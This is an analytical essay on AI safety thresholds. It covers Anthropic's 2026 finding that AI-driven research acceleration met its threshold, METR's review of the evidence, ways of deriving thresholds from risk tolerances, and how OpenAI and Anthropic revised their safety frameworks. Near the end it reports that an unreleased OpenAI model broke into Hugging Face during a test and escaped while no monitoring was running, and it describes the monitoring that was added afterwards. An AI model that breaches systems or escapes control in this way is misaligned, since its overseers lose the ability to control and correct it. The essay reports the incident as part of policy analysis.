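Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR, which had access to some unpublished material, judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it.

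METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. Weak evidence did little harm because nobody thought the model was close to automating research, but by August a small error could matter much more.

Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that research had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner's 2026 newsletter article, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but it believed that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored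 too high for the tests to measure further gains.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report's section on research. METR had seen the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but it would also have been true of 1.2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

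On the same day, METR published a larger study based on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. thezvi quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive.

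The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three internal models that finished training between July and October. Without them, a single jump when Mythos appeared could explain the public scores, with the rate otherwise unchanged.

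After weighing the rest of its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR called uncertain. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers. METR did not think AI could yet contribute highly significantly on its own to the most important stages of training.

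Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* describes the filing it made public on 26 October. Zinner compared three versions of the filing's passage on AI research. In the original, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

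In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that this assessment and the company's statement about where it expects its research to go can both be true, since the assessment is about a single model. Anthropic's definitions make the two easy to confuse. Since April the test has been the pace of progress across models, but elsewhere in the July policy Anthropic still calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold.

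### What the number changed in the argument

The baseline is in dispute only because the threshold is a number. People can agree that progress has accelerated dramatically without choosing an exact period for comparison, but they need one to decide whether it has doubled. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress before it, while Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with rates that owed little to AI. If AI was already helping noticeably in early 2025, METR's baseline is too high and its ratio of 1.9 is an underestimate. But if Anthropic's fastest extended stretch without AI was 10% faster than METR's baseline, the ratio falls to about 1.7.

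Applying the numerical threshold also requires deciding how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. Suppose that METR's 80% is a share of the increase. If the old rate was 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI added 0.72 and other factors added 0.18. Without AI, the rate today would be 1.18, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, progress would have to run at nearly 2.7 times the old rate to be double what it would have been without AI. Yet an 80% share easily satisfies the separate condition that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's wording allows "the rate we'd expect" without AI to mean either the old trend continued or today's research with the AI removed, so the multiple to compare with the threshold could be 1.9 or 1.6. People would have disagreed about the cause even without a numerical threshold, but having one lets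 them calculate how much the disagreement affects the result.

Another disagreement is over what the scores measure. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection appears in Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he puts the acceleration at about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR also repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and sets of tests, and nearly every version still gave a figure of about two. This makes it less likely that the result comes from one odd choice of method, but it doesn't show that a jump from Mythos will become a lasting trend.

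Anthropic's speedup also looks smaller when Rodriguez compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or might have tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic's policy refers to aggregate capabilities, while the index covers tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much. The index can also miss progress. For example, scores in mathematics have not risen much faster even though models have begun to solve famous open problems. And a doubling in points is a doubling in progress only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

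Even with an agreed baseline and index, the published scores do not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of two, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed it. Her colleagues who leaned towards thinking it had not were judging the situation in mid-July, so they may not have disagreed with her about November.

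Anthropic's determination avoids the problem of the interval by relying on a forecast, which creates a dispute over the word "expect" rather than the number. Allowing expectations makes sense because test scores reflect past research, and a company that waited until the trend was certain would act months late. But this is precautionary reasoning inside a numerical threshold, since Anthropic acts before it has observed the doubling and there is no set standard for how sure it must be. Zinner notes that the filing contains no information about which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

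Outsiders can't check the forecast either. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. The Indian Express quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason has merit, because a wider speedup is the danger the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's assessment of the speedup so far and Anthropic's forecast of what comes next.

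This problem came to light because Anthropic used a number. If it had written only that its research was somewhat faster, METR could not have shown readers that the private figures were within 2% of the threshold when the company reported being below it.

The numerical threshold also settled some things. Since April nobody has been able to claim that Anthropic meets this part of the test just because its staff produce more code or feel twelve times as productive. The competing estimates are also on a common scale, and even Ord's is well above one. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. After METR's study he said he had been seriously wrong. He could have defended a forecast of "modest" acceleration much more easily.

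### What followed from meeting the threshold

In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold and that further reports would follow. Its July policy already listed plans for this situation:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
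- assess its models systematically for harmful tendencies
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined
- publish risk reports on this work, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Some of this work had begun before the determination. Anthropic announced in April that it had launched the security projects.

The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its own employees, up to the chief executive, nor even a state-backed team could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats these recommendations as goals and does not commit to meeting them alone. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable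 model, it must argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it must match their protections.

Meeting the threshold therefore did not in itself forbid the release of Mythos 5.2 or any other model. A rule about releases would also leave much of the danger unaddressed, because the most capable models in METR's data were unreleased and in use by Anthropic's own staff, so most of the plans concern how the company develops and guards its models. The policy's separate minimum for outside review is less well suited to a threshold that Anthropic can meet on the basis of what it expects. The policy requires a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, but on 10 November Anthropic had met the threshold without naming any model that had crossed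 it.

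## How the level of a threshold is chosen

Stating a threshold as a number makes it precise but doesn't show that it is in the right place. Anthropic's critics and defenders argued over whether its rate of progress had doubled, and they could do so without asking why the threshold should be a doubling rather than 1.5 or 3 times the old rate. The same problem applies to a weapons threshold set at a 20% success rate for novices.

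The obvious reason to set a threshold at a particular level is that the risk is tolerable below it and intolerable above it. Developers have seldom argued this for their own thresholds, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes as ad hoc and thinly justified. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes figures for the size of the harm, but the company doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept, so *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored it 0% for a fully quantified risk tolerance.

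In established risk management, an organisation decides how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable before it analyses any risks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). AI developers have mostly started from a model's capabilities instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that their threshold definitions are still largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both.

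### Deriving a level of ability from a level of risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a developer or regulator first decide how much risk is tolerable. The limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a stated number of percentage points. Whoever sets the limit also has to specify which harms count, over what period and where, and how directly the model must have caused them.

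The developer then models the paths from the AI system to the harm. For a biological attack, it would trace how advice from the model could help someone obtain a pathogen, produce it in quantity and release it. Mapping every such path is extremely hard for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues would begin with a few key scenarios. The developer uses these to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit if there were no safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer then makes release decisions mainly by testing for the ability.

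The developer does not estimate the risk of each new model, because such estimates are much less reliable than tests of ability. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. Estimating risk also requires knowledge that is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and with what resources.

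However, the derivation uses the same unreliable estimates, so Koessler and colleagues want the risk limit to inform the capability threshold without determining it. A company might calculate that its threshold allows too much risk and still leave it unchanged, because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the calculation. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it means that the company still ultimately sets the level by its own judgement.

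The exercise still has two advantages. A common unit, such as expected deaths a year, lets a developer notice if it has been accepting far more risk from hacking than from biology. The exercise also makes the developer consider how likely the harm is. In 2024, companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could lead to mass harm, and much less on how probable that was. Koessler and colleagues warned that this could make thresholds too strict, since other obstacles might prevent the harm. Critics of precaution make a similar complaint about rules that respond to the mere possibility of disaster.

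### Numerical limits in other industries

Regulators of older technologies publish numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk that a power station kills a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year.

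For risks that fall between two such limits, regulators in many industries require operators to keep making improvements until the cost of another would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. So even these industries combine a numerical rule with a standard that someone has to interpret.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have set their numerical risk limits in three ways. Some looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. A few, notably in shipping, systematically compared costs and benefits. Most appear to have copied a limit from another industry or country, which may be why so many use an annual limit of one in a million on an individual's risk of death.

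Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of this 100,000-fold gap may come from differences in what each limit covers, but it is so large that an AI developer probably can't just look up the correct figure.

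### Two attempts a year or ten

To illustrate the derivation with invented numbers, suppose society tolerates an AI model adding at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. The model multiplies that chance by an uplift factor u. If there are N attempts a year, the added probability is approximately N × 0.01% × (u − 1).

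If a model multiplies attackers' chances of success by u and there are ten attempts a year, the added probability is 0.1% × (u − 1), which reaches the 0.1% limit when u is 2. With two attempts a year, it is 0.02% × (u − 1), which reaches the limit when u is 6. A model that tripled attackers' chances would therefore need safeguards if there were ten attempts a year, but would be well within the limit if there were two. The permitted value of u is three times as high with two attempts as with ten, but the number of attempts is uncertain and no test of the model can determine it.

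The range is wide enough to matter for real thresholds. In the Claude Opus 4 trial, Anthropic's two limits of 2.8 and 5 times applied to scores for written plans. If they had applied to success in real attacks, an uplift of 2.8 times would be too much with ten attempts a year, but an uplift of 5 times would be tolerable with two attempts a year.

### A derivation with real data

Anterola and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiplied the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success, both with and without AI, then added up the differences. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculated that if the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the extra harm would be about $68 billion a year.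 They compared this with a benchmark of $1 billion, taken from California's Senate Bill 53.

The estimate is 68 times the limit, so it can stay above the limit despite large errors in its inputs. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the extra harm is still almost $14 billion. The researchers had assumed that AI would give defenders no help, but when they cancelled all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, $18 billion remained.

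The method was much less informative about a release to vetted customers. For such a release to stay under the benchmark, vetting and monitoring would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. No one knows whether any company's controls achieve this, and the researchers used their own guesses.

The benchmark is also questionable. In the California law, $1 billion is the damage from a single incident, while the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as an order of magnitude. But no legislature has decided that an extra $1 billion a year of fraud and extortion would be intolerable.

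In the end, they proposed requiring enhanced safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed budget of computation. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The researchers preferred this threshold to a success rate such as 5% because they would have to defend any particular percentage. They did not use the calculation to set this minimum threshold, and they wrote that the threshold would stand even if someone revised the harm figures.

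The first appearance of an ability is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but it does not show that the risk has just become intolerable. The threshold also depends on the computation budget. Success rates rise as models get more computation, with no sign yet of levelling off, so a larger budget would make the same threshold stricter. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the researchers also required the lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero. However, with the statistical method they chose, a single success always puts the bound above zero.

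Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet derive a usable threshold for biological weapons. Researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against breach reports and police data. But there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how many people would attempt one, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. Experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage, but they have no record to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues could therefore only describe what a future threshold might look like. Their example was a twofold uplift, a figure taken from Anthropic's own trials.

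### Setting the limit below the intolerable level

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommend setting "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety rather than waiting for better estimates. They put the threshold roughly where the increase in risk becomes substantial, which leaves a margin before it becomes severe.

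For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers treat it as severe if a model raises a non-expert to the level of a human expert. They set the threshold halfway between novice and expert performance. If novices score 20 on a test and experts 80, a model that raises novices to 50 presents an intolerable risk. The gain must also be at least 10 percentage points, so that a trivial improvement does not cross the threshold. The researchers also thought that if any detectable gain counted as intolerable, developers would have a reason not to look for one.

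The reasons given for a safety margin are mostly practical. Tests can miss abilities, and users can get around safeguards or remove them by retraining the model. The margin matters most for models with downloadable weights. Cheaper computing power will also make these models easier to adapt for harmful purposes.

Raman and colleagues also knowingly accept the strictness that Koessler and colleagues warned about. They concede that novices' knowledge about weapons might be tolerable if novices had almost no chance of getting the materials. But without reliable estimates of that chance, they set the threshold conservatively.

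For studies that rate an attacker's chance of success, one proposal is that a model crosses the threshold if it raises that chance by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. This is easier to apply than a calculation that needs the number of attempts, but it may be less cautious than it looks. An attacker has to get through every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If a model raises the chance at one stage from 50% to 75%, it crosses the threshold, and overall success becomes 1.5 times as likely. If it instead raises the chance at another stage from 1% to 25%, overall success becomes 25 times as likely, but the model stays below the threshold because the rise is only 24 points.

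The measure is therefore weakest at the stages that now stop most attackers. The halfway rule could give a different answer for the same model. If experts succeed 40% of the time at the harder stage, the halfway point is about 20%, and a model that raises novices' success rate to 25% has passed that point. A developer that had modelled the whole attack, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, would have noticed the discrepancy.

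The two groups also treat benefits differently. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk, though they would let regulators weigh benefits against lesser risks. Koessler and colleagues would always consider benefits when setting the limit, even if nobody may appeal to benefits afterwards. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds if "intolerable" just means too large for any benefit to outweigh. But someone still has to compare the risk with the benefits to find that level.

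### What evidence can settle

The table shows variations of the invented example to separate two kinds of input. Each row changes one thing in the case with ten attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points.

| Change | Permitted uplift factor | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | |
| There are two attempts a year | 6 | Fact |
| The model's help attracts five more attempts | 1.3 | Fact |
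| Safeguards keep nine attackers in ten from using the model | 11 | Fact |
| Five developers share the tolerance equally | 1.2 | Value |
| Society tolerates 0.01 percentage points | 1.1 | Value |

Each factual input has a true value, even if nobody knows it. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of how many groups have tried to make such weapons. Trials with volunteers give evidence about success rates, and auditors can measure how often people get past a safeguard.

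No trial could show that 0.1 percentage points is the right tolerance. Whoever chooses it has to decide how many deaths would be tolerable in exchange for medical research, cheaper software and the model's other benefits. They also have to decide how much developers should spend on reducing the risk, and whether it would be worse to restrict a harmless model or to release a dangerous one.

Dutch nuclear regulators have made one such choice explicit. They accept a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 10 people, but only a 1 in a billion chance per year of one that kills 1,000. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people and must be 10,000 times less likely. If the regulators gave every death equal weight, they would require it to be only 100 times less likely. The additional factor of 100 expresses an aversion to large disasters, which other people might not share.

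The tolerance also has to be divided among the sources of risk. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast, each of 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. Several AI companies with similar models would likewise have to share a total, because otherwise each could use all of it. Who bears the risk matters too, because the victims of an attack may never have used the model or gained anything from it. This is partly why Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits.

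These value judgements are what critics said the precautionary principle left blank, and developers usually set capability thresholds without stating a tolerance either.

Every threshold nevertheless implies an accepted level of risk. Running the calculation backwards with ten attempts a year shows that a developer that permits an uplift of 2.8 times accepts an increase of 0.18 percentage points in the yearly probability of a successful attempt. The developer may never have calculated or defended that figure. Koessler and colleagues write that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they develop and deploy a model.

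Some choices that look factual, such as the baseline for marginal risk, are partly about values. If the baseline can include models that developers expect their rivals to release, as well as rivals' existing models, each developer can excuse its own recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless.

### The case for stating a number

Supporters of risk limits can accept all of this and still argue that an explicit number is better than a judgement that a company has never written down. People can criticise a stated number, compare it with limits elsewhere and correct it.

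The invented tolerance of 0.1 percentage points amounts to 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a thousand times the highest annual probability that regulators in Koessler and colleagues' survey accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths. Anyone proposing such a lenient limit would have to justify it. They might have a good reason, because the benefits of AI could be very large, or because the limit could cover attacks anywhere in the world, while a transport limit covers one activity in one country.

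A developer has to state a risk tolerance before anyone can check whether its capability threshold is consistent with it. With ten attempts a year and a tolerance of 1 in a million, the permitted uplift factor would be 1.001, which is too small an increase for any realistic trial to detect. A threshold at twofold uplift fits that tolerance only if, without AI, such an attack would succeed about once in a million years. A developer that uses a twofold threshold must therefore either believe that the danger without AI is tiny or accept much more risk than regulators do in other industries.

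A risk limit also gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the calculation can give those estimates "an added veneer of plausibility". If its model has an uplift of 5 times, the company only has to argue for two attempts a year instead of ten to meet the limit. As one remedy, they suggest having different assessors estimate the risk at each stage of an attack. This makes it harder to steer the result towards a release, but it does not help if all the assessors lack the same information.

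The reply is therefore stronger for values than for facts. People can debate and change a stated tolerance at any time, but they can correct estimates of attempts and success rates only if evidence arrives. There is constantly new evidence about cybercrime, but the clearest evidence about biological weapons would be an attack.

### Whether a safety margin is itself precaution

A developer that doesn't know whether to expect two attempts a year or ten might choose the lower uplift limit to be safe. Whether this amounts to precaution depends on how much the developer knows. If it considers the two numbers equally likely, it should expect six attempts, which gives a permitted uplift of about 2.7. This is already much stricter than a limit of 6, and it follows from simply averaging the two numbers.

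If the developer sets the limit at 2 instead, it acts as though the worse possibility were true. Lowering the limit from 2.7 to 2 is precaution in the full sense, because it requires safeguards at a lower level of ability to prevent a mass-casualty attack when the only evidence is that nobody has ruled out ten attempts a year.

Engineers use safety margins without appealing to any precautionary principle. They build a bridge to carry more than its expected load, and because they have tested many samples of the steel, they can calculate how often a bridge with a given margin would fail. A margin for chance variation in a trial with novices is similar, because the margin needed shrinks as more volunteers take part. No comparable data exist on how many people will attempt a biological attack, or on dangerous abilities that every test has missed, so a margin for those unknowns has to come from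 judgement. The halfway rule is a reasonable judgement, but the evidence doesn't favour one half over one third or two thirds.

Koessler and colleagues treat the margin as a choice between two errors, because a stricter limit catches more dangerous models but also burdens more harmless ones. They would use a larger margin when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. A developer could calculate the margin from how bad each error would be, as with the standard of proof for crossing a threshold, but only if it had a probability to put into the formula. Otherwise the margin reflects how cautious the developer wants to be.

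A margin is still better than the wording that critics attacked, because people can dispute its size. Developers can easily lose this advantage by being cautious at every step. Suppose a developer halves the tolerance in the ten-attempt example, doubles the expected number of attempts and doubles the estimated chance of success. Each change looks modest, but together they reduce the permitted uplift factor from 2 to about 1.1. If the developer instead used its best estimate for every input and applied a single margin at the end, outsiders could see how much of the threshold's strictness was due to caution.

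## Who sets thresholds and who may change them

Developers set their own capability thresholds and can revise them. This weakens the main argument for setting a threshold early, which is that a company commits itself before it knows which product the threshold will delay. METR's list of common elements in safety frameworks includes both a promise to stop deploying a model if its safeguards are not ready and a plan for updating the framework over time. A company that finds the promise inconvenient can therefore change it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks while their models were approaching a threshold.

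### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It could deploy a model only if that model rated Medium or lower in all four with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI kept tracking cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, but replaced model autonomy with AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research areas without thresholds and dropped persuasion altogether.

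OpenAI had decided to track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It would deal with persuasion by setting rules for users, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. A reasonable case for this is that an influence campaign usually does its damage gradually, and a company that hosts the model can close the accounts behind it.

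OpenAI had worried about deceptive text from GPT-2, and it later rated its model o1 Medium for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have required it to hold the model back. After OpenAI removed the persuasion category, no persuasion score could block a release. Nothing shows that OpenAI removed the category to avoid having to hold back a model. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is correcting its list of risks or avoiding the limits it imposes, because the same people write the list and sell the models.

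### Clauses on competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival doesn't have comparable ones. Anthropic had introduced a similar clause in 2023 and had already broadened it once, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Policy | What a rival must have done | What the company may do |
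|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version (2023) | Scaled up so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, second version (2024) | Passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards, while making the case to the US government for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Developed or released a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it stays stricter than the rival |
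| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | Nothing | Treat the strongest safeguards as recommendations until rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

The argument for these clauses is about marginal risk. Suppose that ten groups will attempt an attack this year, each with a 1% chance of success. One company then releases an unprotected model that raises the chance to 2%, so the expected number of successful attacks goes from 0.10 to 0.20. A second company has a model that would raise the chance to 2.5% if released without safeguards. This model would add 0.15 expected successful attacks compared with a world without AI, but only 0.05 compared with the world after the first release. Safeguards on the second model would therefore prevent fewer attacks than they would have before the first release, but would cost just as much.

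This reasoning is sound for a single release, provided the rival's model stays available. If the rival adds safeguards a month later, or a government makes it withdraw the model, attackers will use the second company's model instead, and its unprotected release is then responsible for the full 0.15. The second company could restore its safeguards if the model were only available on its own servers, but not if it had published the weights.

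Critics object that the clauses make a threshold depend on the least careful developer. In the example, the second company could release its model under a policy that allowed 0.05 additional attacks. A third developer could then start from the resulting 2.5% chance and raise it to 3%. After four such releases, the expected number of attacks would be 0.40, twice the level the reckless rival created, even though each of the four developers had stayed within its limit.

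OpenAI's conditions resolve part of this objection. If two companies each promise to stay stricter than the other, they cannot keep loosening their safeguards to match each other. However, if the rival has no safeguards, even a weak filter would count as stricter. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase protects more, but OpenAI decides what is meaningful. Anthropic's second version was looser in another way, because it allowed the company to act on a forecast that a rival would soon pass a threshold.

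### Anthropic's version 3.0

Before February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its policy removed this language and the pledge to pause that it implied. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its rivals do. It previously required itself to protect model weights against state hackers at a level above ASL-3, but this is now a recommendation.

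Version 3.0 also dropped the lower threshold for AI research and the duty attached to it. Under the old policy, if a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That duty might soon have applied, because Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold. Anthropic does recommend that developers make a "strong argument" about the risk when they reach the higher research threshold.

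Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy was that it cannot make AI safe by itself. It argued that if it stopped to build safeguards and its rivals didn't stop, the least responsible companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive to find that a model was below a high threshold, because declaring the threshold crossed could have forced a very expensive security programme or a pause.

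Anthropic's actions later in the year fit the second argument. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for AI research. The declaration committed it to a list of plans but did not require a pause. Anthropic might have been slower to admit this if doing so had stopped its work. But a threshold also restrains the company less when crossing it has few consequences, and the added honesty is valuable mainly if someone else acts on the information.

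Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic would now be more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, such a release would have embarrassed the company and might have drawn in regulators. A report that admits the risk is too high and then defends the release would have less effect. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

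They nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The clause on competitors had always given it a way out, although the company let people believe the pledge was binding. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used that clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its release added little risk even when it added a lot. They preferred an open change of policy, with regular risk reports that also cover some models the company uses only internally. Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

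That promise pushes standards up, but the least careful developer still has a great deal of influence. When it has no clear lead, Anthropic promises to delay only if every competitor with a comparable model can show that it is containing catastrophic risk, so a single company's refusal releases Anthropic from the duty. Anthropic would reply that one careless developer really can cause a catastrophe whatever the others do. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer, but a weaker one for doing less in the meantime. Williams and Freund suggest promises Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it deploys very capable models.

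### OpenAI's rewriting of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced another revision. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that its framework, most of it dating from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. It was uncertain about Astra, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

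OpenAI's immediate changes made its practice stricter. The company required continuous monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for all models at or above a certain capability level. The monitoring system examines every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI hadn't been running the system on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do.

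OpenAI also kept using its old thresholds while it worked on new ones. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical under the document it had just said it would replace, although it could have waited for a new definition. A threshold can therefore restrain a company even while the company is revising it. But Astra's abilities were easy to demonstrate, and after the Hugging Face breach a more lenient reading would have been hard to defend in public. Companies can always rewrite their thresholds, but the reaction they expect from people who notice holds them back.

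### What the law fixes

The European Union, California and New York have mostly left the choice of threshold to developers, though legislators could take it away from them.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. For each risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based at least partly on capabilities, or explain why other criteria are better. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The signatory must justify these criteria, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and go ahead with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code does not fix the tiers or the size of the margin, so the developer sets the threshold.

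The Code sets a minimum list of dangers that developers must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. OpenAI must therefore still consider manipulation under the Code, although it dropped persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic must still consider nuclear weapons, which it removed from its policy in version 3.0 without giving a reason. Neither company can shorten the European list by revising its own document. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office their full framework, and any update, within five business days of adopting it. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act, or require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

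In the recitals to the Code, the signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment. The Europeans therefore asked for precaution as well as thresholds.

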